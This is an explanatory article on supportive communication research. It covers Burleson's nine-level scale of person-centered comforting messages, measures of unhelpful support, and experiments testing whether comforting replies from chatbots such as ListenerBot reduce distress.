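# Supportive communication theory and the judging of chatbot replies to people in distress

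## What supportive communication is and when support fails

Supportive communication is verbal and nonverbal behavior meant to help someone who is in distress or need. Examples include a friend's words after a funeral, a nurse's manner at a bedside, and a chatbot's replies to someone describing a bad week. Researchers in communication and psychology have studied it in earnest since the mid to late 1970s. They want to know which messages help and why so many well-meant ones do not.

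Supportive communication is usually defined by its intention. In 2011, MacGeorge, Feng and Burleson described it as behavior "produced with the intention of providing assistance". The online notes *Social Support Theories* reproduce this wording, and MacGeorge and Zhou keep the same idea in a chapter on support and health. A remark therefore counts as supportive if it is meant to help, whatever its effect on the person who hears it. The definition fits people better than programs, for which the purpose of the reply has to stand in for an intention. The help-seeker is the person who discloses a problem, and the supporter is the person or program that replies.

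Support comes in several kinds. Emotional support offers care, sympathy and a chance to talk. Informational support offers facts and advice. Esteem support reminds people of their worth and abilities. Practical support includes money, a lift to the hospital or a covered shift. *Helping may be Harming* (Gray, Spector and colleagues, 2019) uses an older scheme that has "appraisal" support (affirmation and feedback) in place of esteem support, and some scholars add the sense of belonging that a group provides. Emotional, informational and esteem support can consist entirely of words, so they matter most for chatbots.

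### One message and six replies

Take an invented case. A help-seeker writes: "I worked two years for that promotion and they gave it to someone I trained. I feel stupid for caring this much." Six possible replies, lettered for reference:

- A (dismissal): "It's only a job, cheer up."
- B (sympathy and distraction): "I'm so sorry, that's awful. Let's find you a good film for tonight."
- C (names the hurt, says why it makes sense, invites more): "No wonder it hurts. You put two years into this, and you taught the person who got it. What has it been like since you heard?"
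- D (blame): "What did you do to lose it?"
- E (an unrequested action plan): "Ask for written feedback by Friday, update your CV and start applying elsewhere."
- F (takes a side): "Your manager is corrupt and used you."

Any of the six could come from someone who wishes the writer well. Even the sender of D may only want to find out what went wrong, so that it goes better next time. In the message, the writer describes an event and then harshly judges their own reaction to it. They don't ask for advice or accuse the manager.

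Reply C is an example of validation, which means telling someone that their feelings are understandable without judging the facts or who was right. Reply F judges both and is an extreme case of endorsement, which means agreeing with a person's account of what caused an event or who is to blame. It is extreme because the supporter takes the help-seeker's side with an accusation that the help-seeker never made. C would rank well above A on Burleson's scale for comforting messages, which orders replies by how far they acknowledge the other person's feelings.

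### Four tests of unhelpfulness

Unhelpful support is a reply meant to help that worsens distress or hinders the person in dealing with the problem. Applying this definition requires finding out what happened to the recipient afterwards. Gray and colleagues, who study workplaces, instead rely on the recipient's opinion. They call support unhelpful if the recipient believes that a colleague or supervisor meant well but perceives the act as unhelpful or harmful. Much confusion about "unhelpful" replies comes from switching between these two definitions, and at least four separate tests are in use.

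The simplest measure is the recipient's rating. Researchers ask people how helpful, sensitive or welcome a message was, straight after it or from memory. Ratings are easy to collect, and nobody is better placed than the recipient to answer some questions, such as whether a message felt insulting. But people may rate a message highly because it was kind, even if it didn't make them feel better.

A change in distress is harder to measure because it takes at least two readings, and preferably a comparison with a different reply or none. Seehausen, Kazzer and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Empathic Paraphrasing*, interviewed 20 people about a social conflict in their own lives, using ten standard open questions. After each answer, the interviewer either paraphrased what the person had said or only took notes. Throughout the interview, the researchers collected ratings of the person's emotional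 state, bodily measurements and voice recordings. This design let them link a shift in feeling to a particular kind of response.

Trained observers can also code the reply itself. They read it and assign it to a category under written rules, usually with no knowledge of how the recipient took it. Since coders can disagree, researchers report how often two of them reach the same verdict. Raw agreement flatters coders when one category is very common, so many researchers prefer kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond what chance alone would produce:

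κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score a little or a lot. When Gray and colleagues sorted 116 workplace incidents into 11 categories, a fourth researcher independently matched the team's choice for 100 of them, or 86.21 percent. If both the team and the fourth researcher used the categories in their final proportions, chance would produce about 17 percent agreement, and kappa would be about 0.83. If there were only two categories, helpful and unhelpful, and both coders called nine replies in ten helpful, chance agreement would be 82 percent, and the same raw agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.23.

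Most people ultimately care about later consequences, such as whether the person sleeps, becomes depressed, asks for help again, or does something sensible about the job. These are also the hardest to attribute to a single reply, because so much else happens in the meantime.

A reply can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, Batenburg and Das (2014) had participants disclose a stressful event either emotionally or in a way that already included some reappraisal, which means coming to see a distressing situation, or one's reaction to it, in a more bearable way. Participants then received a reply that encouraged reappraisal, a reply that offered sympathy, or no reply. They evaluated the sympathetic replies positively, but only the reappraisal replies reduced distress, and only among people who had disclosed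 emotionally. For the others, no type of reply made a difference.

The sympathetic replies got good ratings but reduced distress no more than silence did. This doesn't show that they hurt anyone. A reply labeled "unhelpful" may be useless or harmful, and chatbot designers would need to address the two problems differently.

The six replies can also do well on one test and badly on another. Reply B looks much like the sympathy in that experiment, so the help-seeker might appreciate it but feel no better. Coders would mark Reply D as blame from its wording alone, even if this help-seeker wanted a frank review of what went wrong. Reply E might annoy the help-seeker tonight but prove useful in a month. Reply F could be very welcome this evening and still lead to a disastrous conversation with the manager tomorrow. These are guesses about an invented person, but the four tests don't rule them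 out.

Programs now do part of the coders' work. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as helpful or unhelpful. The Muffin system of 2024 used one in training a dialogue system, which is a program, such as a chatbot, that converses with a person turn by turn in ordinary language. An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of text-generating program behind current chatbots) that scores replies against a written rubric. Classifiers and LLM judges normally work from the text of the exchange, with no measurement of the help-seeker's distress before or after it. If such a program agrees closely with human coders, it has learned to apply their rules, but this agreement doesn't show whether the rules track distress.

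### What recipients report about support that misfires

Much of the early evidence comes from studies of bereaved people. Wortman and Lehman (1985), in *Reactions to Victims of Life Crises*, challenged the common assumption that people value others' attempts to support them. In one study, people who had lost a spouse or a child reported frequently hearing remarks such as "I know exactly how you feel", "It was God's will" and "It's a good thing you have other children", which they commonly judged unhelpful.

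Lehman, Ellard and Wortman found in *Social Support for the Bereaved* that most people do know what to say, so failed support needs another explanation. They asked 94 bereaved people to describe attempts to support them. These people most often named advice and encouragement to recover as unhelpful (roughly replies E and A), and they valued contact with someone in a similar position and chances to express their feelings. When the researchers asked 100 other people what they would do or say to help a bereaved person, most of the answers fell into the helpful categories.

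So the problem may not be a lack of knowledge about what helps. In *Bereavement Following Suicide and Other Deaths*, a study of 112 undergraduates, Thompson and Range similarly conclude that people may be able to give helpful support hypothetically but not in reality. Supporters may also make unhelpful remarks less often than recollections suggest. Anyone asked to recall such a remark will find one, and may remember a single mention of "God's will" after forgetting twenty decent condolence letters. These recollections show that certain remarks grate, but they are weak evidence of how often supporters make them.

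To measure such experiences more systematically, Ingram and colleagues published the Unsupportive Social Interactions Inventory in 2001. It has 24 items, each describing a way in which others might have responded when the respondent turned to them during a stressful time. McInnis, McQuaid and colleagues (2015), in *The moderating role of an oxytocin receptor gene polymorphism*, used it with answers running from 0 (none) to 4 (a lot), and they describe its four subscales as follows:

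| Subscale | What the other person does | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Distancing | Disengages, in behavior or emotionally | "Would not seem to want to hear about it" |
| Bumbling | Behaves in an awkward or uncomfortable way | "Would try to cheer me up when I was not ready to" |
| Minimizing | Plays down the person's concerns | "Would feel that I was overreacting" |
| Blaming | Finds fault or criticizes | "Would make 'I told you so' or similar comments" |

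Reply D fits the blaming subscale. Reply A is harder to place, because "it's only a job" minimizes and "cheer up" sounds like the bumbling item. Researchers have had the same trouble. *Early life adverse experiences and loneliness among young adults* (Landry, Asokumar and colleagues, 2022) lists the item about cheering up under minimizing. Reply F agrees too eagerly, which fits none of the four subscales: distancing, bumbling, minimizing and blaming.

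McInnis and colleagues gave the inventory to undergraduates, once about their parents and once about their peers, and compared the scores of 225 of them with their symptoms of depression. A correlation (*r*) shows how closely two measures rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Depression correlated at .59 with unsupportive responses from parents, which means the two measures share about a third of their variance, and at .44 with unsupportive responses from peers.

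These figures are large for the field, but they don't show that the remarks made anyone depressed, because the students reported everything in one sitting. A depressed student may remember a parent's comments as harsher than they were, or may face more impatience at home because the low mood has lasted for months. The data also can't be used to rank the four kinds of failure, because the subscales correlated with one another (from .42 to .65) and the researchers merged them into a single score.

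### Unhelpful support at work

Gray and colleagues asked workers to recall a time when someone had tried to help them and the help was no use, and derived their 11 categories from the 116 usable answers. They then wrote survey items, borrowed others from the Unsupportive Social Interactions Inventory, and cut the pool from 47 items to 28 using factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike. Seven types remained. A later 24-item version has six, without the one for conflicting advice from several people.

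| Form | What goes wrong | Incidents, of 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The help leaves the recipient feeling insulted or attacked | 11 |
| Imposing | The helper forces unwanted help on the recipient | 7 |
| Partial | The help is incomplete, imprecise or unclear | 27 |
| Undependable | The helper takes on a task and does it late or badly | 22 |
| Shortsighted | The helper takes over and teaches the recipient nothing | 4 |
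| Uncomforting | The helper tries to console and the recipient feels no better | 1 |

The six forms account for 72 of the 116 incidents. They exclude the most common type, impractical help (28 incidents), because its survey items were not consistent enough with each other. Only one incident was a failed attempt at comfort, so the scheme is more useful for judging botched tasks than replies to someone who is hurt. For the disappointed employee, D would count as critical, E as imposing and A as uncomforting.

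It is also uncertain whether all six are separate. Ponsteen and Holm (2026), in *Whose helping hurts?*, gave the scale to 157 working adults, who rated both coworkers and supervisors. The items for critical, undependable and uncomforting support each formed a clean group, but those for imposing support scattered across several. This weakens the case for treating unrequested advice as a well-defined failure, although the sample was small for so many items.

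Gray and colleagues surveyed 176 employees in various jobs and 496 nurses. In both samples, people who reported more unhelpful support from coworkers also reported more burnout, more physical symptoms such as headaches, and less confidence in their own competence. The correlations with the various forms of strain ranged in size from .33 to .64. The links remained when the researchers controlled for current mood or for the amount of helpful support, so unhelpful support seems to be more than a lack of helpful support.

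They also argue that unhelpful support can do more damage than no support, but the evidence for this is thinner. It consists partly of recollections, such as that of a worker who felt obliged to give a clumsy comforter a "pity laugh". It also includes a comparison of correlations, in which unhelpful support was significantly more strongly linked to strain than helpful support in four of twelve cases, while the difference went the other way in one. Neither survey compared people who got bad help with people who got none. They also predicted that unhelpful support would make workload, conflict and other stressors more damaging, but only two of 36 analyses supported this, and twelve pointed in the opposite direction.

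The survey questions are part of the difficulty. An item such as "are not helpful when trying to comfort me" already includes a judgment of the help, so an unhappy respondent can agree with it whatever the coworker did. Semmer, Kälin and colleagues (2025), in *Dysfunctional Social Support*, tried to avoid this by asking only what helpers do. Their eight items describe people who help but also, for example, reproach the person, suggest a solution too early, do not really listen or quickly turn to their own problems. Among 468 Swiss employees, such behavior was associated with more strain and worse attitudes to work. The effects were not strong, but they remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, other stressors, ordinary support and the employee's strain in an earlier wave of the survey.

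That last control brings the study closer than the others to testing later consequences. Semmer and colleagues see it as a reason to think that strain did not simply produce the complaints about helpers. But the earlier wave dates from 2001, and employees answered the questions about helpers only in 2007, together with the final questions about strain. Their strain could have risen first during those six years and affected how they described the people who tried to help.

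## Person-centeredness and the scale for comforting messages

Surveys of this kind link clumsy help to strain, but they can't show which words did harm. Brant Burleson, a communication researcher at Purdue University, focused on the words themselves. His scale ranks comforting messages by their person-centeredness, which is how far a message acknowledges, legitimizes and helps to explore the other person's feelings. According to Zdybel's *Emotional Support* (2015), J. L. Applegate developed the procedure, and Burleson tested and standardized it in the early 1980s.

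To collect messages, Burleson described upsetting situations and asked people what they would say. In one, everyone in a class is invited to a birthday party except the speaker's best friend. The speaker has a party to look forward to, and must put that aside to see the situation from the friend's point of view.

### The nine levels

The scale has three bands of three levels each. Low-band messages deny the person's feelings. Moderate-band messages recognize the feelings only implicitly, by distracting, sympathizing or explaining. High-band messages recognize the feelings openly and help the person articulate them, find reasons for them or see them in a wider context. Zdybel reproduces Burleson's sample replies, which all deal with the missing party invitation.

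| Level | What the speaker does | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Condemns the feelings | Anyone who felt that way would be "no friend of mine" |
| 2 | Challenges their legitimacy | "There is nothing to be upset about – it's just an old party" |
| 3 | Ignores them | There have been other parties, and she should be happy about those |
| 4 | Diverts attention from the situation | "When it's my party, I will invite you" |
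| 5 | Acknowledges the feelings but doesn't help the person understand or cope with them | "I am sorry you feel bad" |
| 6 | Explains the event without discussing feelings | "Maybe your invitation to the party got lost in the mail" |
| 7 | Names the feelings but not their source | "I know you feel bad about not going to the party" |
| 8 | Acknowledges the feelings and explains them | "It's not fun being left out. Maybe it's a mistake." |
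| 9 | Helps the person see the feelings in a wider context | "I know it hurts – you can feel rejected", followed by a guess that the host's parents limited the guest list |

The bands differ more in explicitness than in warmth. A level 5 reply can be very kind without explicitly addressing the friend's feeling. Replies near the top also focus more on the person's reaction and less on the event. Zdybel's reason is that the same event can please one person and distress another, so searching for the objective cause of a feeling does little to help the person who has it.

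The scale covers only words, so a hug does not affect the score. It also does not measure whether a message is true. The samples for levels 6, 8 and 9 all include a guess about why the friend was not invited, and the level 9 reply would keep its rank even if the host had left the friend out on purpose.

Reply A ("It's only a job, cheer up") is the easiest of the replies to the disappointed employee to place. Its first half is the same as the level 2 sample, except that it mentions a job instead of a party. "Cheer up" tells the employee to feel differently without discussing how they feel now. One coder might read that as a second challenge to the employee's feelings, and another might read it as ignoring them, which is level 3. Both levels are in the low band.

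In Reply B, "I'm so sorry, that's awful" is level 5 and the offer to find a film is level 4. The reply would score 5 if coders used its highest level and 4 if they used the level it ends on, so they need a rule for mixed replies before they start.

Reply C begins with "No wonder it hurts", which names a feeling and treats it as legitimate. It then explains the feeling by mentioning the two years of work and the trainee who got the promotion, which makes it level 8. Coders could disagree about whether the closing question raises it to level 9. The question invites the writer to explore the feeling further, as a level 9 message should, but doesn't put the feeling in a wider context, so a strict coder would rate the reply 8. To qualify more clearly for level 9, the reply could add that people who lose something they worked hard for often feel foolish for having wanted it.

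All of these disagreements are between neighboring levels, and the usual statistics give such disagreements little weight. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *What to Say When Seeking Support Online*, had students answer a post on a mock forum, and three coders independently scored about 30 percent of the answers on the nine levels. Their intraclass correlation was .80. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the messages rather than the coders, and a gap of one level lowers it far less than a gap of six. Coders can evidently tell A from C, but they could reach .80 and still often confuse 8 with 9.

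### Ratings and relief

The order of the levels comes from a theory, and ordinary people might have ranked the messages differently. In 1985, Burleson and Samter tested whether they agreed with it in two studies. In the first, 73 female students each talked with a woman who pretended that her long-term boyfriend had just left her. The researchers coded videotapes of the conversations, and both the actress and an observer rated each student's sensitivity. Students who used a larger share of high-level strategies were rated as more sensitive. In the second study, 148 students rated and ranked a list of prepared messages, and the theory's order explained over 95 percent of the variance in their answers.

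Figures that large are rare in research on people, and the study's design partly explains this one. The students saw the messages side by side, and each message was a clear example of its type. Effects tend to be much smaller when each person sees only one message, as a distressed person normally does. Also, nobody in either study needed comforting. The woman in the first was acting, and the students in the second were judging sentences on paper.

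High and Dillard's 2012 meta-analysis statistically combined the results of 23 studies. Messages that were more person-centered had greater actual effectiveness, meaning that recipients' distress eased more or they coped better. Person-centeredness was more strongly associated with perceived effectiveness, which is how helpful people judged the messages to be. The associations were weaker in studies that used a confederate, a person whom the researchers train to play the supporter. Participants in these studies typically talk about a problem of their own, so the weaker associations come from a setting closer to everyday comforting than reading a list of written messages.

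In a live conversation, comfort depends on more than how person-centered the words are. *The effects of nonverbal immediacy and verbal person centeredness* (Jones and Guerrero, 2001) reports an experiment with 216 people that varied how person-centered a confederate's words were and how warm the confederate's manner was (nonverbal immediacy). Both influenced how good the comforting seemed, and the results did not support the idea that manner takes precedence over words. Person-centered comfort can also work by text. *The Influence of Communication Modality on Verbal Person-Centered Supportive Conversations between Friends* (Youngvorst, 2018) compared 246 pairs of friends who talked in person, over Skype or by text message. Neither the friends nor outside raters judged the quality of support significantly differently across the three channels. However, the pairs were established friends, who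 could presumably imagine the tone of voice behind a text.

The scale also looks less decisive in natural talk than in scripted messages. *Discovering the Fabric of Supportive Conversations* covers 402 conversations about everyday stressors between strangers, friends and couples. The researchers sorted the speaking turns into six types: acknowledgment, advice, question, elaboration, hedged disclosure and reflection. The types barely differed in person-centeredness, with a question scoring about as high as an acknowledgment. *Say you'll be there* points out that much of the research relies on trained confederates, and that less is known about which specific responses help in ordinary conversation.

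### How comforting is supposed to work

In 1998, Burleson and Daena Goldsmith proposed the theory of conversationally induced reappraisal to explain how comforting works. It assumes that emotions depend on appraisals, a person's judgments about what an event means for them. A supporter usually can't undo the event, but a conversation can lead the person to judge it differently. The theory's central claim, as Janson (2012) summarizes it in *The Impact of Emotional Distress*, is that lasting emotional change requires the distressed person to reappraise the situation, and that supporters contribute by helping the person make sense of it.

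The disappointed employee's message contains such an appraisal: "I feel stupid for caring this much." Reply C accepts the hurt and asks the writer to say more. While describing the past few days, the writer may come to think that caring was reasonable after two years of effort, or that one decision by one manager is a poor measure of the work. According to the theory, C helps by getting the writer to talk in a way that makes a new conclusion possible, without supplying one. Reply A immediately offers a new appraisal, that the job doesn't matter, but the writer has already tried that thought and felt stupid as a result.

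Jones and Wirtz (2006), in *How does the comforting process work?*, ran the first empirical test of the model. They had 258 people talk about an upsetting event with a confederate who showed low, moderate or high person-centeredness and nonverbal warmth. More person-centered comfort encouraged people to put their thoughts and emotions into words. Doing so was associated with more reappraisal, which was strongly linked to feeling better. But person-centered and warm support also had a direct effect on improvement. The path through positive emotion words and reappraisal accounted for only about 14 percent of the effect of person-centeredness.

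The theory therefore describes one route to relief, and apparently not the main one. The evidence for that route is also weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because the researchers controlled what the confederate did but not how much each participant reappraised. Some participants may have used more positive words and viewed the event more kindly because they already felt better.

Batenburg and Das's experiment, in which sympathy did no better than giving no reply, tests reappraisal more directly because the supporter supplies it. The analysis covered 115 people, most of them female students. They wrote for 15 minutes about their most stressful current experience. Some then read a reply that seemed to come from another participant but was identical for everyone in the same condition. The sympathetic reply called the story impressive and included the line "I understand how it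 must have felt". The reappraisal reply expressed admiration for how the writer had dealt with the situation and described it as something to learn from.

Among participants who had written emotionally, negative feelings on a five-point scale averaged 1.64 after the reappraisal reply, 2.35 after the sympathetic reply and 2.19 after no reply. The difference between the sympathetic reply and no reply was not statistically significant. Physical complaints such as headaches followed a similar pattern. Yet participants rated the two replies almost identically for appropriateness, pleasantness and supportiveness (3.17 for reappraisal and 3.21 for sympathy, out of 5). These ratings had a correlation of only .09 with negative feelings, so the ratings alone would have suggested that the two replies worked equally well.

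This result counts against the assumption that recognizing feelings is enough to relieve them, and it fits the claim that reappraisal matters. It does not show that high person-centeredness fails. Batenburg and Das tried to match the two replies on person-centeredness, and neither reply could name a particular feeling or give a reason for it, since each had to suit any story. The sympathetic reply belongs somewhere between levels 5 and 7, closer to B than to C.

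This evidence has limitations. Each type of reply consisted of a single text, and the reappraisal text also complimented the writer, which could have lifted the mood by itself. The researchers measured feelings only after the reply, so they could compare groups but not track how each person's distress changed. When they controlled for the seriousness of the topic, the interaction between type of writing and type of reply narrowly missed significance for emotions (p = .059), although the same differences between replies remained.

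### When wording matters less

Reappraisal takes thought, and people don't always think hard about what others tell them. Burleson and colleagues built their dual-process theory of supportive communication around this point. Recipients respond mainly to a message's content when they are motivated and able to think about it. Otherwise, they rely more on surface cues, such as the supporter's sex or whether the supporter is a friend.

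The theory implies that wording matters most when distress is moderate. A slightly annoyed person has little reason to think carefully about a reply, and Janson notes that an elaborate reply may draw attention to a problem that had not seemed upsetting. Someone overwhelmed by distress may be unable to take in even the most sensitive message.

The test results are not entirely consistent. In *Testing a Dual-Process Theory of Supportive Communication Outcomes*, 328 people imagined a mild or moderate problem and rated messages from a friend or an acquaintance. The effect of person-centeredness on their ratings depended on how strongly they believed support was generally available to them, and on how this belief combined with the severity of the problem. The evidence for the prediction about friends and acquaintances was only modest.

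Janson varied the degree of upset and found that it did not significantly change people's preferences. At every level, highly person-centered messages brought the largest improvement, followed by moderate and then low ones. Pham (2017), in *Delivering Social Support via Online Health Messages*, asked 243 people to imagine they had gained three pounds or been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, and then showed them a health newsletter. More person-centered newsletters produced more emotional improvement and better attitudes toward the message, with no sign that the effect depended on which bad news the reader had imagined. Person-centeredness did not affect readers' intentions to change their behavior.

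These results weaken the prediction about severity but don't settle it. Imagining a diagnosis probably doesn't impair anyone's ability to follow a paragraph, so the claim about overwhelming distress has hardly been tested. Rains and High (2021), in *The Effects of Person-Centered Social Support Messages on Recipient Distress over Time*, later tested predictions from both theories in a conversation with a computer program.

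A more basic challenge comes from psychologists who doubt that recipients should notice support at all. Janson reviews their work on "invisible support", which the supporter regards as support but the recipient doesn't. Bolger, Kessler and Zuckerman had couples keep diaries for five weeks while one partner prepared for the New York bar exam. Examinees adjusted better when their partners reported giving support that the examinees had not noticed. A later analysis of the same diaries linked emotional support that examinees noticed to worse moods. In a laboratory experiment, Bolger and Amarel had participants prepare a speech. A confederate offered some of them tips directly, while others overheard the confederate ask the experimenter for the same tips. Those who overheard the tips reported less distress.

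This work is limited evidence against highly visible support such as Reply C. The diaries leave open whether noticing support worsened the examinees' mood or bad days prompted more obvious support. In the speech experiment, the visible messages were tips, one of them from someone who said the participant could use some help. Protecting people's belief in their own ability was an important part of the effect, so the experiment is a better argument against conspicuous instruction than against acknowledging someone's feelings. Janson tried to compare the two traditions in a single study and found that participants had trouble evaluating invisible support, understandably, since asking someone to rate a message as comfort makes the support visible.

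### Resistance to being comforted

The scale ranks messages low in person-centeredness as poor comfort, but it doesn't explain why they might leave someone feeling worse. One possible explanation is psychological reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to restrict their freedom. Tian, Solomon and Brisini (2020), in *How the comforting process fails*, asked 325 married adults who had been through a marital disagreement to evaluate a hypothetical message from someone in their social network. Messages low in person-centeredness seemed more domineering and worse argued. They were also more likely to seem threatening to the recipient's freedom, and this perceived threat was associated with more reactance and less emotional improvement.

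Reply A fits this account well. "Cheer up" is an order about something the employee could reasonably consider private. If the account is right, the employee may defend the disappointment against the supporter and hold on to it more firmly. However, the study compared better and worse messages only with each other, so it can't show that a dismissive message is worse than silence. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, adds that the messages were artificial and that most participants were white, heterosexual and in their first marriages.

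Later work extends the idea beyond marriage. Brisini and Wang (2024), in *Support features, psychological reactance, and support outcomes*, found that reactance also played a mediating role among friends and dating partners, and that the variables were related in similar ways in both groups. *The Role of Person-Centered Messages, Parallel Disclosures, and Reactance* (2025) reports a laboratory study and an online survey about support after a parent's death. Moderately person-centered messages provoked less reactance than messages low in person-centeredness and gave better support.

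In some of the messages about a parent's death, the supporter also mentioned a bereavement of their own. Similarly, the speaker in Burleson's level 9 sample recalls having missed parties too. The effects of such disclosures depended on when they came and how person-centered the rest of the message was, so adding "I lost my father as well" does not reliably move a message up the scale. Reactance did not explain the differences in effect.

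### Sex and culture

Critics have asked whether this attention to feelings reflects the tastes of a particular group. In *The experience and effects of emotional support* (2003), Burleson considers whether a preoccupation with feelings is most characteristic of white, middle-class women in the West. He contrasts this with his own view that men and women want largely similar things from close relationships.

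His evidence about men and women comes from questionnaires on how important various communication skills are in a friend or partner. Women rated comforting somewhat higher than men did, and men gave slightly more weight to storytelling and persuasion. But both sexes rated comforting, boosting a person's self-esteem and managing conflict well above storytelling, persuading and informing. Other researchers found the same pattern among mature adults, siblings and friends of the opposite sex. These answers support the scale only indirectly, because a person can value comforting skill in a friend and still dislike a particular level 8 message.

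The supporter's sex can also affect how people react to a message. According to Purdue News, Burleson and Amanda Holmstrom expected women to hold other women to a higher standard and to like them less when their comforting fell short. Instead, they found that women strongly attached to a traditional feminine role preferred female comforters to male ones, even when both used the same kind of well-meant but ineffective message. This is consistent with the dual-process theory, which allows identical words to produce different reactions.

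There is less evidence on ethnicity. Wendy Samter and colleagues asked Euro-, Asian- and African-Americans how sensitive and effective they found various comforting strategies, and how they weighed helping a friend talk about feelings against giving the right advice. The University of Delaware reports both similarities and differences between the groups. The differences are reason enough not to assume that a ranking American students endorsed will hold for everyone who writes to a chatbot.

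### Are there really nine levels?

High and Dillard concluded that researchers need to define the differences between the nine levels more precisely and test them. The order within each band is the weakest part of the scale. It isn't obvious that suggesting the mail was lost (level 6) comforts anyone better than saying "I am sorry you feel bad" (level 5), or that condemning a feeling is always worse than ignoring it. Anyone who averages the scores also assumes that the steps are equal, although going from denying a feeling to accepting it in some form (level 3 to 4) is a bigger change than going from one mildly kind reply to another (level 4 to 5).

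Raters can agree very closely with the scale without distinguishing all nine levels. Suppose that raters see one message from each level, notice only the three bands, and score each message 1, 2 or 3 according to its band. The nine-level order would still explain 90 percent of the variance in their ratings. Most of a figure like Burleson and Samter's 95 percent could therefore come from the three bands alone.

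Many experimenters have used only three levels (low, moderate and high), and even then moderate and high messages don't always differ in effect. Janson's participants reported more improvement after high than after moderate messages, but in the two studies on the death of a parent, people considered the two equally effective. The evidence that low messages do worse than the rest is much more consistent. For the disappointed employee, the case for preferring B to A is therefore stronger than the case for preferring C to B.

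## Whether comforting messages work when a program sends them

Burleson built his scale from things people say to other people. A friend who says "no wonder it hurts" has presumably set aside their own concerns for a moment, and the help-seeker knows it. A program has no concerns of its own to set aside. This should matter little if people are comforted by the new view of events that the words prompt, and Reply C should then beat Reply A whether a chatbot or a person sends them. But if comfort comes from knowing that somebody cares, even a level 9 message could fail to comfort when a chatbot produces it.

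### The ListenerBot experiments

*Evaluating the Scope and Theoretical Mechanisms of Person-Centered Social Support* (Rains, Pavlich and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that tested whether comforting messages work when they come from a program not designed to seem human. People discussed a problem of their own with "ListenerBot", which was supposedly a computer program for listening to people. It actually followed a script, so everyone in the same condition got the same replies, either high or low in person-centeredness, whatever they had written.

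In both experiments, distress fell more after the highly person-centered replies. The researchers used path models, which estimate how well a proposed chain of causes fits the data. In the chain that fit, these replies made people see their feelings as valid, which led them to reappraise the situation, and reappraisal lowered their distress. This supports part of the theory of conversationally induced reappraisal. But the replies did not affect how people discussed their thoughts and emotions, although that discussion is an important part of the theory. Perhaps an acknowledgment can prompt a reappraisal that the person never types out. As in Jones and Wirtz's study, the order of the steps is partly an assumption.

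In a follow-up experiment, *Support seeker expectations, support message quality, and supportive interaction processes and outcomes*, 234 students talked to ListenerBot about a current problem, most often their studies or a relationship. The program asked five questions and gave a fixed reply to each answer. Highly person-centered replies acknowledged the student's emotions and tried to help the student see the situation differently, while replies low in person-centeredness denied and criticized the emotions. Students rated nine emotions before and after the conversation.

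The quality of the replies had a very large effect on how caring and helpful students found ListenerBot (eta squared = .39) and a modest effect on how much their distress fell (eta squared = .06). Eta squared is the share of variation in an outcome associated with the difference between groups. The groups differed by about 1.6 standard deviations in their opinion of the program and by about half a standard deviation in how much their distress fell. So the gap between perceived and actual effectiveness that High and Dillard found with human supporters also appears with a chatbot.

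An effect of half a standard deviation is still respectable for a 190-word script, and it is about the same as in earlier studies where people discussed their own problems with a trained confederate. The students also had little doubt that ListenerBot was a computer program; their agreement with that statement averaged 6.49 on a seven-point scale. Wording can therefore matter even when people believe they are talking to a program.

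The replies again made no significant difference to how much students wrote or how often they used emotion words and words such as "understand" and "reason". Students who felt more relief did tend to have a better opinion of ListenerBot, though this is only a correlation.

The experiment was also an easy test of the theory, because the comparison script criticized people's feelings, which makes it closer to Reply A than to Reply B. There was no moderate condition, so the experiment can't show that Reply C works better than Reply B when a program sends them. It also didn't have a human supporter deliver the same script. *I Get by With a Little Help From My Bots* (Beattie and High, 2022) points out that without such a comparison, researchers can't tell whether human and machine support are equivalent.

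The experiment did vary the program's reputation. Before the conversation, some students were told that earlier users had rated ListenerBot very unhelpful 95 percent of the time, others were told the reverse, and a third group was told nothing. Students who heard bad reports thought less of ListenerBot afterwards than those who heard good ones (eta squared = .08) and wrote less to it (eta squared = .03), but their distress did not fall significantly less. The good reports left expectations at the middle of the scale, no higher than in the group that was told nothing, so the experiment compared students with low and neutral expectations but did not test high ones.

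### When distress falls after poor replies

In a later study by Rains and High, *The Effects of Person-Centered Social Support Messages on Recipient Distress over Time*, 281 people rated their distress before and after talking to a computerized supporter, and after each of its four messages. Further messages high in person-centeredness reduced distress, though not at a steady rate, while further messages low in it changed little. Yet distress fell significantly in both groups from before the conversation to after it.

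The improvement after poor replies does not show that the replies helped. People had put a problem into words, which may bring relief by itself, and time had passed. They also gave the first rating just after calling a current problem to mind, which may be when it feels worst.

The ListenerBot experiments can't show whether the program's replies helped people recover or slowed their recovery, because they had no silent control, a group that gets no reply. Batenburg and Das's experiment included such a group. In an invented example, a person's distress falls by 0.3 points after a reply. If it would have fallen by only 0.1 had the program asked its questions and otherwise stayed silent, the reply helped. If it would have fallen by 0.6, the reply slowed the person's recovery, even though they feel better than when they started.

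Whether a chatbot appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a randomized study of 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student reported lower loneliness afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Loneliness over two weeks differs from distress about a lost promotion, but a supportive chatbot could reasonably be expected to help more than writing one sentence a day.

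### The same words under a different label

The ListenerBot experiments varied the wording and kept the sender the same, while other researchers change only what people believe about the sender. *AI can help people feel heard* separates the actual source of a message from the presumed one. AI-generated messages made recipients feel more heard than messages from people did, but recipients felt less heard when they realized that a message came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, AI and human messages did about equally well when accurately labeled, because the AI's better wording roughly offset the penalty for being labeled as AI.

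It is well established that people rate comforting messages lower when they believe an AI wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-generated replies to their own emotional situations, labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants rated the "human" replies as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. Those who suspected, without being prompted, that the supposed human had used AI also found the replies less supportive.

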